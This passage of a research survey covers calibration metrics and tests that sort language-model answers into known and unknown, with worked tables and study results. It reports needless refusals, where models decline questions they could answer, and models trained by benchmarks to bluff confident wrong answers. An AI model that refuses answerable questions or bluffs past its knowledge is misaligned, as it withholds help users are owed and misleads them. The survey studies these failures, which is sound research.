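*Learning to Test* (2026) gives a general argument for why detectors need such assumptions. Two systems can behave identically in every situation covered by the training data, yet in new situations one becomes unstable and the other does not. Any test based on the available data raises the alarm equally often for both systems. If it gives a false alarm for the stable system 5% of the time, it detects the unstable one only 5% of the time. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses similar reasoning to show that detectors that keep adjusting to new, unlabelled inputs also need an assumption that separates harmless changes from unfamiliar inputs.

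KWIK learning assumes that the truth is always in the set of hypotheses. Montasser's learner does not assume this, but its guarantee is only as good as its best hypothesis. Halpern and colleagues' guarantee requires that the agent's chances of discovery not fall too quickly, and Zhu and colleagues' guarantee requires that unknown states not be unusually valuable. The guarantee for the sensor's detector requires that faults stay a known distance from normal readings.

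Additional normal readings would not confirm that distance. An engineer could test it by breaking some sensors on purpose and recording what they report, but only for the kinds of fault the engineer has thought of.

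## What does calibration measure, and what does it miss?

Guarantees for learners and detectors depend on assumptions about what lies outside their models, and designers can rarely check those assumptions. A more direct test is to ask an agent how confident it is in each answer and then count how many answers were right. The test shows how often an agent is wrong when it claims to be nearly certain, and these confident errors are the unknown unknowns here.

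An agent is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate at every level. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, write the condition as

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

To apply this to answers, let X be a random question, f(X) the agent's confidence in its answer, and Y the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The left-hand side is then the success rate among questions where the agent states the same confidence. If the agent states 70% confidence on ten questions and gets seven right, it is perfectly calibrated on those ten.

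### Three scores for the same answers

Researchers use several scores to judge stated confidence, and three are especially common:

- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate. Each confidence level counts in proportion to the number of answers at that level.
- The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − result)² over all answers. Lower is better.
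- *AUROC* is the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It measures discrimination.

Suppose four agents answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right.

| Confidence the agent states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 100% for its right answers, 0% for its wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |
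| 90% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 90% for its right answers, 80% for its wrong ones | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1 |

An agent that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. An agent that reports 100% when it is right and 0% when it is wrong is also perfectly calibrated, and its confidence completely separates its successes from its failures. Expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 for both agents, so it doesn't capture this difference.

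The Brier score distinguishes them because it combines calibration with discrimination. If an agent states confidence c on a group of questions and its success rate there is s, its Brier score for the group is

(c − s)² + s(1 − s)

The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second is smallest when the agent's confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. For the agent that always says 90%, the terms are 0.09 and 0.24. For the agent that says either 90% or 80%, the second term is 0 and the whole score of 0.26 comes from poor calibration.

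Someone with a record of past answers could correct that last agent's stated confidence by reading 90% as 100% and 80% as 0%. This method does not work for the agent that always says 60%, because it states the same confidence whether its answer is right or wrong.

A perfectly calibrated agent still makes confident errors, but only as often as its confidence implies. Of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, one in twenty is wrong.

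### The choice of questions

An agent's calibration depends on where the questions come from, because it is defined for a randomly drawn question. Suppose that half of the 100 questions are about geography and half about history, and that the agent that always says 60% gets 45 of the geography questions right but only 15 of the history ones. Its success rate is 60% on the mixture, 90% on geography and 30% on history. If the next user asks only about history, the agent's ECE rises from 0 to 0.30, although the agent hasn't changed.

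*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a chart that can reveal such cancelling errors. It splits the answers at each confidence level into two groups, chosen so that their success rates differ as much as possible. Drawing it requires information about the questions as well as the confidences and results.

Any agent that is ever unsure will be miscalibrated on some set of questions, because each answer is either right or wrong while its confidence is somewhere in between. Suppose an agent reports 60% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. If an examiner repeats only the 40 it got wrong, it will report 60% confidence again and get none right. Test designers can cause a milder version of this effect when they make a test harder by removing questions that a model answers correctly. The model may then look overconfident even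 if it was calibrated on the original set.

The agent that says 100% or 0% stays calibrated on any selection from these 100 questions, because its confidence matches the result on every question. But it could still say 100% and be wrong on a new kind of question.

### Estimating the error from a sample

In the examples so far, agents use only one or two confidence levels. But an agent that states 61.3% for one answer and 61.4% for the next may never use the same number twice, which leaves only one result for estimating each success rate. Researchers therefore usually group nearby confidences into *bins*, such as 50–60%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its success rate. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used this binned version of ECE as its main measure. According to Lane, whose review covers 82 measures, researchers have proposed about ten new ones a year since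 then.

Binning can hide calibration errors completely. Suppose an agent gives 50 answers a confidence of about 52% and gets 10 right, then gives another 50 a confidence of about 58% and gets 45 right. All 100 answers fall in the 50–60% bin, where the average confidence and the success rate are both 55%. The binned error is therefore 0, even though confidence differs from the success rate by about 32 percentage points in each group.

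Small samples cause the opposite problem. An agent with a true success rate of 60% gets exactly six out of ten questions right only a quarter of the time. If it states 60% confidence on every question, its measured ECE on ten questions will average about 0.12 even though it is perfectly calibrated.

The estimated ECE can also depend on the number of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's stated confidences on a general-knowledge test clustered at a few values, such as 90, 95 and 100. Switching from 10 bins to 20 changed the estimated ECE by up to about 13%. With so few distinct values, one could skip binning and compare each value with the success rate of the answers given at that confidence.

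This sensitivity does not always affect comparisons between methods. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), a study of models that label the parts of an image, found the same ranking of calibration methods with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. Researchers can also use a procedure to choose the number of bins, such as the one in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), which keeps adding bins as long as the success rate rises from each bin to the next.

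One problem with ECE itself is that a tiny change in an agent's stated confidence can change it greatly. Suppose an agent says 50% for every answer and gets half of them right, so its ECE is 0. If it then learns to say 50.1% for the right answers and 49.9% for the wrong ones, its discrimination becomes perfect, but its ECE rises to 0.499. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites a general proof by Błasiok and colleagues that an agent can be arbitrarily close to perfect calibration and still have an ECE of almost 0.5.

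Chatterjee and Barber also make precise an earlier result that no method can estimate ECE reliably in every case. They use a version of ECE that squares the gaps. If the agent's possible confidences include a range around 50%, then for any method there are cases where its average estimate is wrong by about 0.125 or more, however many answers it uses. This is because no finite sample can rule out a success rate that jumps up and down between the sampled confidences.

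Their alternative, rankECE, puts the answers in order of confidence instead of binning them, multiplies each answer's error (its result minus its confidence) by the error of the next answer, and averages the products. Neighbouring answers have nearly the same confidence, so if their success rate differs from their confidence by g, the product averages about g². In the example where binning hid all the miscalibration, rankECE would be about 0.10, close to the square of 0.32. On average, rankECE never overestimates the squared ECE, and it badly underestimates the squared ECE only if the success rate fluctuates a lot as confidence rises.

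### Two reasons for saying 50%

Even a perfect estimate of calibration would not show *why* an agent is unsure. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from X-rays whether a broken bone will need a cast. The model might predict 50% because the scan is ambiguous and such a break may or may not need a cast. It might also predict 50% because it can't distinguish two kinds of scan, one where a cast is always necessary and one where it never is. A better model could remove the second kind of uncertainty but not the first.

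Researchers call uncertainty due to chance *aleatoric* and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge *epistemic*. The model is calibrated in both situations, because half the patients need a cast either way. If each scan comes with one result and the model cannot tell the scans apart, the data are an even mixture of yes and no in both situations, so more records of the same type would not help to distinguish them.

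Two independent results for the same case can reveal the difference. For example, we can toss the same coin twice. Suppose an agent gives every coin in a collection a 50% chance of landing heads.

| Coins in the collection | How often two tosses of a coin agree | Variance due to chance | Variance due to lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half land heads 90% of the time, half 10% | 82% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
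| Half always land heads, half always tails | 100% | 0 | 0.25 |

The total is 0.25 in every row. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) gives the general rule. If m is the average probability of the event among cases with the same forecast, the total is m(1 − m). This equals the average variance within each case plus the variance of the true probabilities across cases.

### Calibration on pairs

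Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. They train a model to predict two independent responses to the same question, and let it use the first when predicting the second. They compare the model to a student who peeks at a classmate's answer. An expert gains nothing by peeking, so a student whose answer improves must have lacked some knowledge.

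Let p be the probability the model gives to a response before looking, and p′ the probability it gives to the same response after seeing it once. If the model is calibrated on pairs, then

variance due to lack of knowledge = p × (p′ − p)

For the coins that land heads 90% or 10% of the time, p is 0.5 and p′ is 0.82, so the variance is 0.16. Johnson and colleagues call a model *second-order calibrated* if both its probabilities and its estimates of this variance are correct on average. They prove this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs.

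The researchers tested the method on small pictures, each labelled by more than 50 people. Models had to predict what share of people would choose each label, which required distinguishing pictures that people found ambiguous from pictures the model had not learned to recognise. The researchers then made the task harder by scrambling the middle of each picture and adding extra classes. A standard approach, which measures disagreement among eight separately trained networks, estimated a squared error of 0.014 on both tasks, but the actual error rose from 0.053 to 0.148. The best model trained on pairs estimated errors of 0.054 and 0.153, close to its actual errors of 0.052 and 0.150. Ordinary ECE hardly changed for the eight networks, so it did not reveal that they had become much worse.

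A ratio p/p′ below 1 is a useful sign of ignorance when there are many acceptable responses, since each may have a low probability even if the model knows the answer. Suppose a model is describing a digit of π, and would say "it's even" with probability 0.10 if it knew that the digit was even. If it does know this, seeing the response changes nothing, and p/p′ is 1. If it has no idea whether the digit is odd or even, p is 0.05 and p′ is 0.10, so the ratio is 0.5.

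Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs and responds only when the ratio is at least 0.95, at most 5% of its responses will be ones that the true source would never give. In a test with a small language model trained on statements about π, the rate of false statements was usually slightly below this kind of limit. However, the ratio was occasionally 10,000 or more, which is impossible for a calibrated model. This tended to happen when the response was malformed.

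Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from pairs to groups of k results. Their *higher-order calibrated* model predicts the whole mixture of true probabilities, for example "half of these coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%". Two results per case are enough to estimate the average and the variance, but different mixtures can share both, and telling them apart takes more results. For yes-or-no outcomes, calibration on groups of k brings the predicted mixture to within 1/√k of the true one on their measure of distance, so calibration on groups of 100 guarantees a distance of at most 0.1.

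A model that reports how unsure it is about a probability can have errors that cancel out, just as an ordinary model can. Suppose it gives a probability of 50% with high confidence for events that happen 70% of the time, and 50% with low confidence for an equal number of events that happen 30% of the time. Overall, the events happen 50% of the time, so the model appears calibrated even though both forecasts are wrong. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a stricter condition, under which each of these two forecasts has to match how often its own events happen.

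The main limitation of all these methods is that they need repeated results. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that a patient's health outcome happens only once. They suggest asking several experts to label each case, but this measures disagreement among experts rather than variation in the outcome. If every doctor shares a mistaken belief about a type of fracture, their labels will always agree, and a model that predicts those labels perfectly will appear to have nothing left to learn. A second answer from the same model cannot replace a second result either, because it shows only how much the model's answers vary.

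### Criticism of the two-way division

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss normally counts as chance, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better. The line between chance and ignorance therefore depends on how the coin is modelled.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use these two terms for too many different quantities. For example, a popular formula for epistemic uncertainty measures how much new data would reveal about a model's parameters, according to the model's own predictions. This is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, and it can be very poor, but researchers often treat it as the actual amount.

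Bickford Smith and colleagues start instead from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. They define an agent's uncertainty as the lowest loss it can expect, given its beliefs. If the loss is a Brier score, an agent with credence 0.6 minimises its expected loss by reporting 60%, and that expected loss is 0.24. How much of this uncertainty is reducible depends on what data the agent could get and how it would learn from them.

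Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that some uncertainty is neither due to chance nor removable with more training data. The usual division leaves this kind out, because many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. In a medical version of Young's example, a clinic treats only adults, and whether a drug works in children is a yes-or-no fact unrelated to any adult's results. A model trained on the clinic's records should give a 50% probability that it works in children. This uncertainty isn't due to chance, because the answer is fixed, and more adult records would not reduce it, though one child's result would remove it.

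Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: chance, ignorance that more of the same data would reduce, and ignorance that only data from a different source would reduce. The example also shows why a good calibration record for one kind of question may be worthless for another. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated on adults, nobody could infer from this how it would do on children.

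For a system that answers questions, a more practical distinction may be whether the fault lies in the question or in the system. If the question lacks necessary information, the system should ask the user for it, whereas if the question is beyond the system's ability, it may need a search or a calculator. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 language models from 2024 and 2025 to answer each question, say that it lacked necessary information, or say that it was beyond their ability. The models were generally better at recognising faulty questions than their own limits. On questions that required factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 for recognising faulty questions and 29 for recognising its own limits. A single confidence figure would not have shown whether the problem was in the question or the model.

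### Scores that reward "I don't know"

A test's scoring rule affects whether a model benefits from saying "I don't know". Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An agent with credence 0.1 in its best guess expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth gives partial credit for "I don't know", but may still rate it below an answer that contains invented facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise models for such tests teach them to bluff.

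Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. As in the calculation for the medical assistant that could pass a case to a doctor, answering is then worthwhile only if the agent's credence is above t. When t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (They give it as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) An agent with credence 0.8 expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, while one with credence 0.7 expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain.

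Right-or-wrong grading would give all four agents in the earlier table 60 points if they answered every question. With a threshold of 0.75, their scores are very different:

| Confidence the agent states | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | Always abstains | 0 |
| 100% for its right answers, 0% for its wrong ones | Answers 60 questions | 60 |
| 90% for every answer | Answers all 100 | 60 − 120 = −60 |
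| 90% for its right answers, 80% for its wrong ones | Answers all 100 | 60 − 120 = −60 |

The agent that always says 60% loses no points because it is calibrated, but it earns none because it does not discriminate. The agent that says 90% or 80% discriminates perfectly but still gets the worst possible score here, because both numbers are above the threshold.

A tester could instead ask for a numerical confidence and grade it with the Brier score, which rewards honesty. Lower scores are better. An agent with credence 0.6 expects a score of 0.24 if it says 60% and 0.33 if it says 90%, and saying 60% gives it the lowest expected score. Kalai and colleagues prefer thresholds, partly because numerical confidences can sound unnatural in conversation. A tester can vary the threshold t and check whether the model abstains at the right times, a property they call *behavioural calibration*.

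Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used. The proposal is new in stating the threshold openly and in changing the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate tests for false statements will be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They cite Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that such tests had "struggled to gain traction".

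The proposal has weaknesses, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It penalises a trivial slip as heavily as a dangerous one, and it does not easily accommodate partial answers such as "sometime in autumn". The choice of t is somewhat arbitrary. A model that abstains correctly when the instructions mention a penalty may go back to guessing when a user mentions none. The threshold also does not prevent errors that a model makes with confidence above t.

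Some tests from 2026 do reward abstention. The medical exams with the correct option removed give credit for acknowledging the gap, and Ren and colleagues' benchmark gives credit for identifying its cause. But these tests are new and specialised, whereas Kalai and colleagues want to change how established benchmarks are scored.

### Questions nobody asked

Every score described here needs a question, an answer and someone who can mark it, so it misses whatever nobody asked about. Suppose an assistant diagnoses 1,000 patients, states 90% confidence each time and gets 900 diagnoses right. It is perfectly calibrated on those diagnoses. But if nobody asked whether the treatments it recommended were safe with the patients' other medicines, its score would be the same even if half the combinations were dangerous.

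A related problem arises when the list of answers leaves out a possibility, and here the unknown unknowns are cases of unawareness. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about how to describe a problem from chance and ignorance, which both arise within a chosen description. A calibration test relies on such a description, so when doctors record an undescribed virus as influenza, they undercount unlisted diseases and also mark the assistant right for making the same mistake.

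## How do researchers sort a language model's answers into known and unknown?

Calibration tests require a model to state its confidence, but researchers can also sort answers using only what the model does. They ask a question from a set with an answer key and place the result in one of the four cells of Rumsfeld's table:

| | The model can answer correctly | The model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **It answers** | Known known | Unknown unknown |
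| **It declines** | Unknown known | Known unknown |

Researchers usually sort a question into known or unknown by asking it several times, because a language model picks its words partly at random and its answers can differ. If the share of right answers reaches a chosen threshold, the question counts as known. In these tests, an "unknown unknown" is a question counted as unknown that the model answers anyway. This is similar to a confident error, but the model may have been uncertain without expressing it.

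### Ten questions and three thresholds

Suppose a model answers each of ten questions ten times, then gets each question once more with the option to decline. The last three columns show each question's category under three thresholds (KK is a known known, UK an unknown known, and so on).

| Question | Right answers out of 10 | In the test, the model | Threshold: 1 right | Threshold: 7 right | Threshold: 10 right |
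|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | answers | KK | KK | KK |
| B | 10 | answers | KK | KK | KK |
| C | 10 | declines | UK | UK | UK |
| D | 9 | answers | KK | KK | **UU** |
| E | 8 | answers | KK | KK | **UU** |
| F | 7 | declines | UK | UK | **KU** |
| G | 4 | answers | KK | **UU** | UU |
| H | 2 | declines | UK | **KU** | KU |
| I | 0 | answers | UU | UU | UU |
| J | 0 | declines | KU | KU | KU |

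The number of unknown unknowns rises from one to two to four, although the model behaves identically in all three columns.

Researchers use all three thresholds, and others. *REIN* (2026) counts a question as one the model can answer if at least one attempt succeeds, and describes the resulting boundary as relative to the model, the number of attempts and the settings. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) looks for about 80% right answers that also agree with each other. *KScope* (2025) replaces the fixed threshold with statistical tests of whether the answers differ from random guessing and whether one answer clearly dominates.

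If one correct answer in ten is enough to label a question known, a model that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 94% chance of passing. If all ten answers must be correct, a model that gets a question right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of passing. A threshold in the middle can give borderline questions different labels on repeat tests. If the model's true success rate on a question is 70% and the threshold is seven out of ten, about a third of repeat tests will label the question unknown.

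Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They asked five openly available models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English, eight times each. They called a fact known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. When they repeated the test, 98.9% of the unknown labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. The unknown label is therefore fairly reliable for obscure facts, while the weak label depends a good deal on chance.

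### Datasets for teaching "I don't know"

In an early paper, *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) turned the four-cell test into a training method. They used Llama 2, a family of models from 2023 that almost never declined a question unless prompted to. They asked each model each trivia question ten times and counted the question as known only if all ten answers were right. They then trained the model to give one of its own right answers to known questions and a fixed refusal to the rest.

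Unlike the ten-question example, their scoring uses the label from the ten earlier attempts only when the model declines to answer in the final test. If the model does answer, a right answer counts as a known known and a wrong one as an unknown unknown. This avoids calling question D an unknown unknown when the model has just answered it correctly, but it also counts lucky guesses as knowledge.

After training, the results on 11,313 test questions were as follows:

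| Model | Known known | Known unknown | Unknown known | Unknown unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 57.8% | 22.7% | 10.8% | 8.7% |

The smaller model rarely gave a wrong answer, but it achieved this by declining about two-thirds of the questions. It declined 84% of those it did not know and also 43% of those it did. (The logic S4 has no unknown knowns at all. The test can find them because it looks at whether a model declines, which is a different matter from whether it knows that it knows.)

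Cheng and colleagues' main measure is the *truthful rate*, the sum of the first two cells. The smaller model scored 74.8% after this training, against 66.9% when they only told it to say "I don't know" if it did not know. Training it to prefer good responses over bad ones reduced the needless refusals and raised the rate to as much as 79.0%. A program that declined every question would score 55.0%, the share of questions labelled unknown.

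They also found that the truthful rate rose with the threshold, and concluded that a high threshold helps a model tell what it knows from what it does not. The rise is unsurprising, though, because a higher threshold relabels some questions from known to unknown. Refusals to answer those questions then count as successes instead of failures, even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

 

The labels also have to be made for the model being trained. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller Llama on labels made for a different model, Mistral 7B, its truthful rate fell from 74.8% to 69.0%. One model's gaps are a better guide to another's when the facts are obscure than when they are ordinary trivia. Aijaz and colleagues, who tested obscure facts, found that models from different families largely lack the same ones. For any two such models, the facts unknown to both made up 75–91% of those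 unknown to at least one, while the corresponding figure for known facts was only 16–61%. But each model lacked 67–93% of the facts in each language, which makes a large overlap in unknown facts likely.

### The same test with pictures

The 2026 study *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* applies the method to models that answer questions about images. So that errors would reflect missing knowledge rather than misperception of the image, the researchers used another model to remove unclear pictures and questions that required only reading or simple perception. They asked each remaining question ten times and set the threshold at 70%. The 3,000 test questions were about 60% known and 40% unknown.

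The study defines all four cells but reports only the known knowns, the known unknowns and their sum. Needless refusals and wrong answers therefore appear only as a joint remainder. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B when the prompt did not mention declining:

| | Known known | Known unknown | Other two cells together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8% | 1.8% | 52.4% |
| After training on example responses | 34.4% | 32.7% | 32.9% |
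| After training that also contrasts good and bad responses | 45.9% | 14.1% | 40.0% |

Training on examples gave the highest truthful rate, 67.1%, but the last column shows a drawback. The model knew the answers to about 60% of the questions but answered only 34.4% correctly, so for at least 25.6% of all the questions, it knew the answer but either declined or got it wrong. The published figures do not show how many it declined, which a user would want to know before choosing between the two kinds of training.

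The authors also measured how likely the model was to produce the words of a refusal. Before training, it gave each piece of the refusal an average probability of about 0.45 on unknown questions and 0.41 on known ones. After the contrastive training, the figures were 0.53 and 0.47. The authors take the gap as proof that the model has internalised the limits of its knowledge. That seems too strong, because refusals became more likely on both kinds of question and the gap grew only from about 0.04 to 0.06.

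### How reliable does knowledge have to be?

All of these studies repeat a question in the same wording, but Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) also varied the question in *Humanity's First Exam*. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four versions, which differ in details such as names or layout but require the same skill. From six attempts at each question, they estimated how often a model would get at least one answer right in 16 attempts at a family, four per version, and how often it would get all 16 right.

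| Model | At least 1 of 16 right | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 100% | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.8% | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Depending on the criterion, the weakest model knows either nearly everything on the test or less than a fifth of it.

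Chance errors explain part of the drop, since a model that gets each answer right 99% of the time, independently, will get 16 in a row right only 85% of the time. But on average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and among the better models most families with any failure had only one troublesome version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models got 78 of the 108 attempts at that version wrong, but only 11 attempts at the other three versions combined. A researcher who used only one version could therefore have concluded either that most of the models had the skill or that most lacked it, depending on the version.

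Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these figures do not describe everyday use. The test also measures perception more than stored facts, since visual errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. People also made mistakes. They got 90.8% of the original versions right on a single try, and nobody tested them on all four versions.

### What counts as declining

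The table's other axis is also unstable, because the same gap in knowledge can be a known unknown with one prompt and an unknown unknown with another. When Aijaz and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 in Arabic, it said "I don't know" or something similar for 51.5% of the facts it didn't know, but for only 5.0% when they asked in English. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that admitted ignorance when asked a question directly, but invented a detailed answer when the prompt first asked whether it knew.

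A model may also decline for reasons unrelated to ignorance. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between answering, saying that they did not know, and refusing on policy grounds. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the policy refusal for 67% of the questions. A test that recorded only whether the model declined would have counted these refusals as signs that it recognised its own ignorance.

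Recent models differ in how readily they answer "I don't know". *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of recent financial information, compared forced choices with a version that allowed this answer. For all five models, allowing it lowered overall accuracy but raised accuracy on the questions they answered. GPT-6 Astra was especially likely to answer only a few questions. That could be good judgement or excessive caution, depending on how many of the declined questions it could have answered correctly (the unknown-known cell).

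### A faulty question or a gap in the model?

The four-cell table puts all justified refusals in one cell. Ren and colleagues split that cell in two by having models identify whether a question lacked information or exceeded their ability. They drew more than 3,500 questions from six existing datasets. Some had no definite answer, such as maths problems with a necessary number removed, and they labelled these the same way for every model. The others had definite answers, and they counted one as beyond a model's ability if that model failed to answer it correctly.

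Extended reasoning did not reliably help models recognise their own limits. On the reasoning problems, the version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning scored 84.8 out of 100 on this measure. The version with extended reasoning scored 0, although it solved slightly more problems (80.0% against 78.9%). Ren and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems leads a model to expect a solution, so when it finds none, it attributes the failure to the question rather than to its own limits. *PhantomBench* (2026) summarises a consistent finding from another test, AbstentionBench, that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining. The pattern is not universal, since GPT-5 mini scored 89.5 with extended reasoning.

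Under this scoring, a model that declines a problem it could have solved gets credit for recognising a limit, because declining also counts as failing to answer. Unknown knowns are therefore misclassified as known unknowns, and only a fall in accuracy would reveal them.

An earlier test also found that models tend to attribute their uncertainty to the question rather than to their own limits. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, gave models questions that were ambiguous, lacked a necessary document or were too hard for them. The best model identified the cause of the uncertainty 55% of the time. Llama 3 70B identified 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 2% of those that were too hard, because it labelled nearly everything ambiguous. Its overall accuracy was 41%, compared with 38% for a program that always answered "ambiguous".

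### Labels attached in advance

Some researchers skip the repeated questioning and decide in advance which questions a model cannot answer. In *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, for example, Subramanyam Sahoo had the model Qwen3-14B combine pairs of questions from seven fields, including biology and economics, into 7,347 new questions, and labelled all the new questions unknown unknowns.

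Sahoo then tested whether a simple classifier could predict a question's label from a model's behaviour. The test used 300 ordinary exam questions labelled known knowns, 300 harder variants labelled known unknowns and 300 of the combined questions, labelled unknown unknowns. The model answered five phrasings of each question, and the classifier used only how much the five answers differed. It chose the right label 44.9% of the time, against 33.3% for random guessing. It recognised 63% of the unknown unknowns but only 19% of the known knowns.

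The labels are a bigger problem than the low accuracy. They record where a question came from, and nobody checked whether the model could answer it or would admit that it could not. Even a perfect classifier would show only that combined questions produce more varied answers, perhaps because they are longer or more open-ended. The label also does not fit unawareness, because a model that writes a question can evidently represent it.

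Sahoo also trained the model to respond with a "certificate" naming the knowledge it lacks. The model produced one in the correct format for 99.5% of 735 test questions. But all 735 were combined questions, so a model that always issued certificates, even for questions it could answer, would have done just as well. If a certificate is accurate, the question is a known unknown, because the model has identified its own ignorance.

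Meng and colleagues' results show why a test with unanswerable questions also needs answerable ones. They wrote 240 questions with no supported answer, using invented names, unsupported combinations of real things or missing details, and mixed them with 960 answerable ones. Qwen3-8B answered "I don't know" to every unanswerable question in the test set, but also to 36% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B had a better balance, giving that answer to 92% of the unanswerable questions and 6% of the answerable ones.

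Even that balance could come from the style of the questions. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on patterns of letters and words, and it separated the unanswerable questions from the others with an AUROC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory" and "festival" helped it identify the invented questions. Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that style matters. With only an instruction to admit ignorance, their model declined 92% of questions about made-up entities but just 54% of the real trivia questions it did not know. *PhantomBench* supports the use of invented concepts, reporting that a model's behaviour on them reliably indicates its behaviour on rare real ones. That may hold for its own questions, but anyone using a different set would have to check it for such cues.

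### From wrong answers to unrecognised ignorance

These tests most directly identify wrong answers that a model gave instead of declining. Some of these answers express doubt. Kelly and colleagues had two AI models look for signs of doubt in the failed answers, and one found them in 19% of cases, the other in 13%. The four-cell table would put these hedged errors in the same cell as the confident ones.

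Researchers need an answer key because a model can be consistently wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors where a model gives the same wrong answer in its main response and in 15 further samples. Any method that treats agreement between answers as a sign of knowledge will count these answers as known, even though they are among the most important errors to catch.

Unrecognised ignorance is harder to establish from a model's answers alone. Aijaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that Llama 3.1 computes internally just before it starts to answer. The classifier separated facts the model knew from facts it never got right with an AUROC of 0.95, and question length and topic popularity could not explain this result. Yet the model admitted ignorance on only 5% of the English facts it lacked, so its internal computations contained information about its ignorance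 that its answers rarely reflected.

Whether such a model has failed to recognise its ignorance depends on what recognition requires. If it is enough for the information to be somewhere inside the model, many of its unknown unknowns are known unknowns that it does not report. If the model must also be able to use the information, the classifier's success is weak evidence of recognition, because outside researchers trained the classifier using the answer key. They also gave it only clear cases, leaving out the weak facts whose labels often changed on retesting.

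Unawareness is even harder to detect, because a question brings up a possibility that the model might never have considered. An automated questioner can widen the search. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) built an agent that chooses each question based on how uncertain the model's previous answers were. But the agent can only ask questions that its own question-writing model can generate, and it counts a confident wrong answer as knowledge.

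Open-ended requests could reveal possibilities that a model overlooks. A tester could ask a medical assistant many times for possible causes of a fever, then check which diseases it never lists but can describe when asked about them. This would not reveal diseases for which the assistant lacks the concept. Li and colleagues estimate how many more items such requests would eventually produce, but to recognise a particular omission, the tester needs a list that includes the missing disease.

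## How well do AI systems judge what they know and can do?

Aijaz and colleagues' classifier could usually identify from Llama 3.1's internal numbers which facts the model lacked, but the model's answers rarely reflected this. Researchers test how much of that information a model uses in judging itself by asking it to predict how well it will do and comparing the prediction with the result. Here, an unknown unknown is a confident error about either the world or the model's own abilities.

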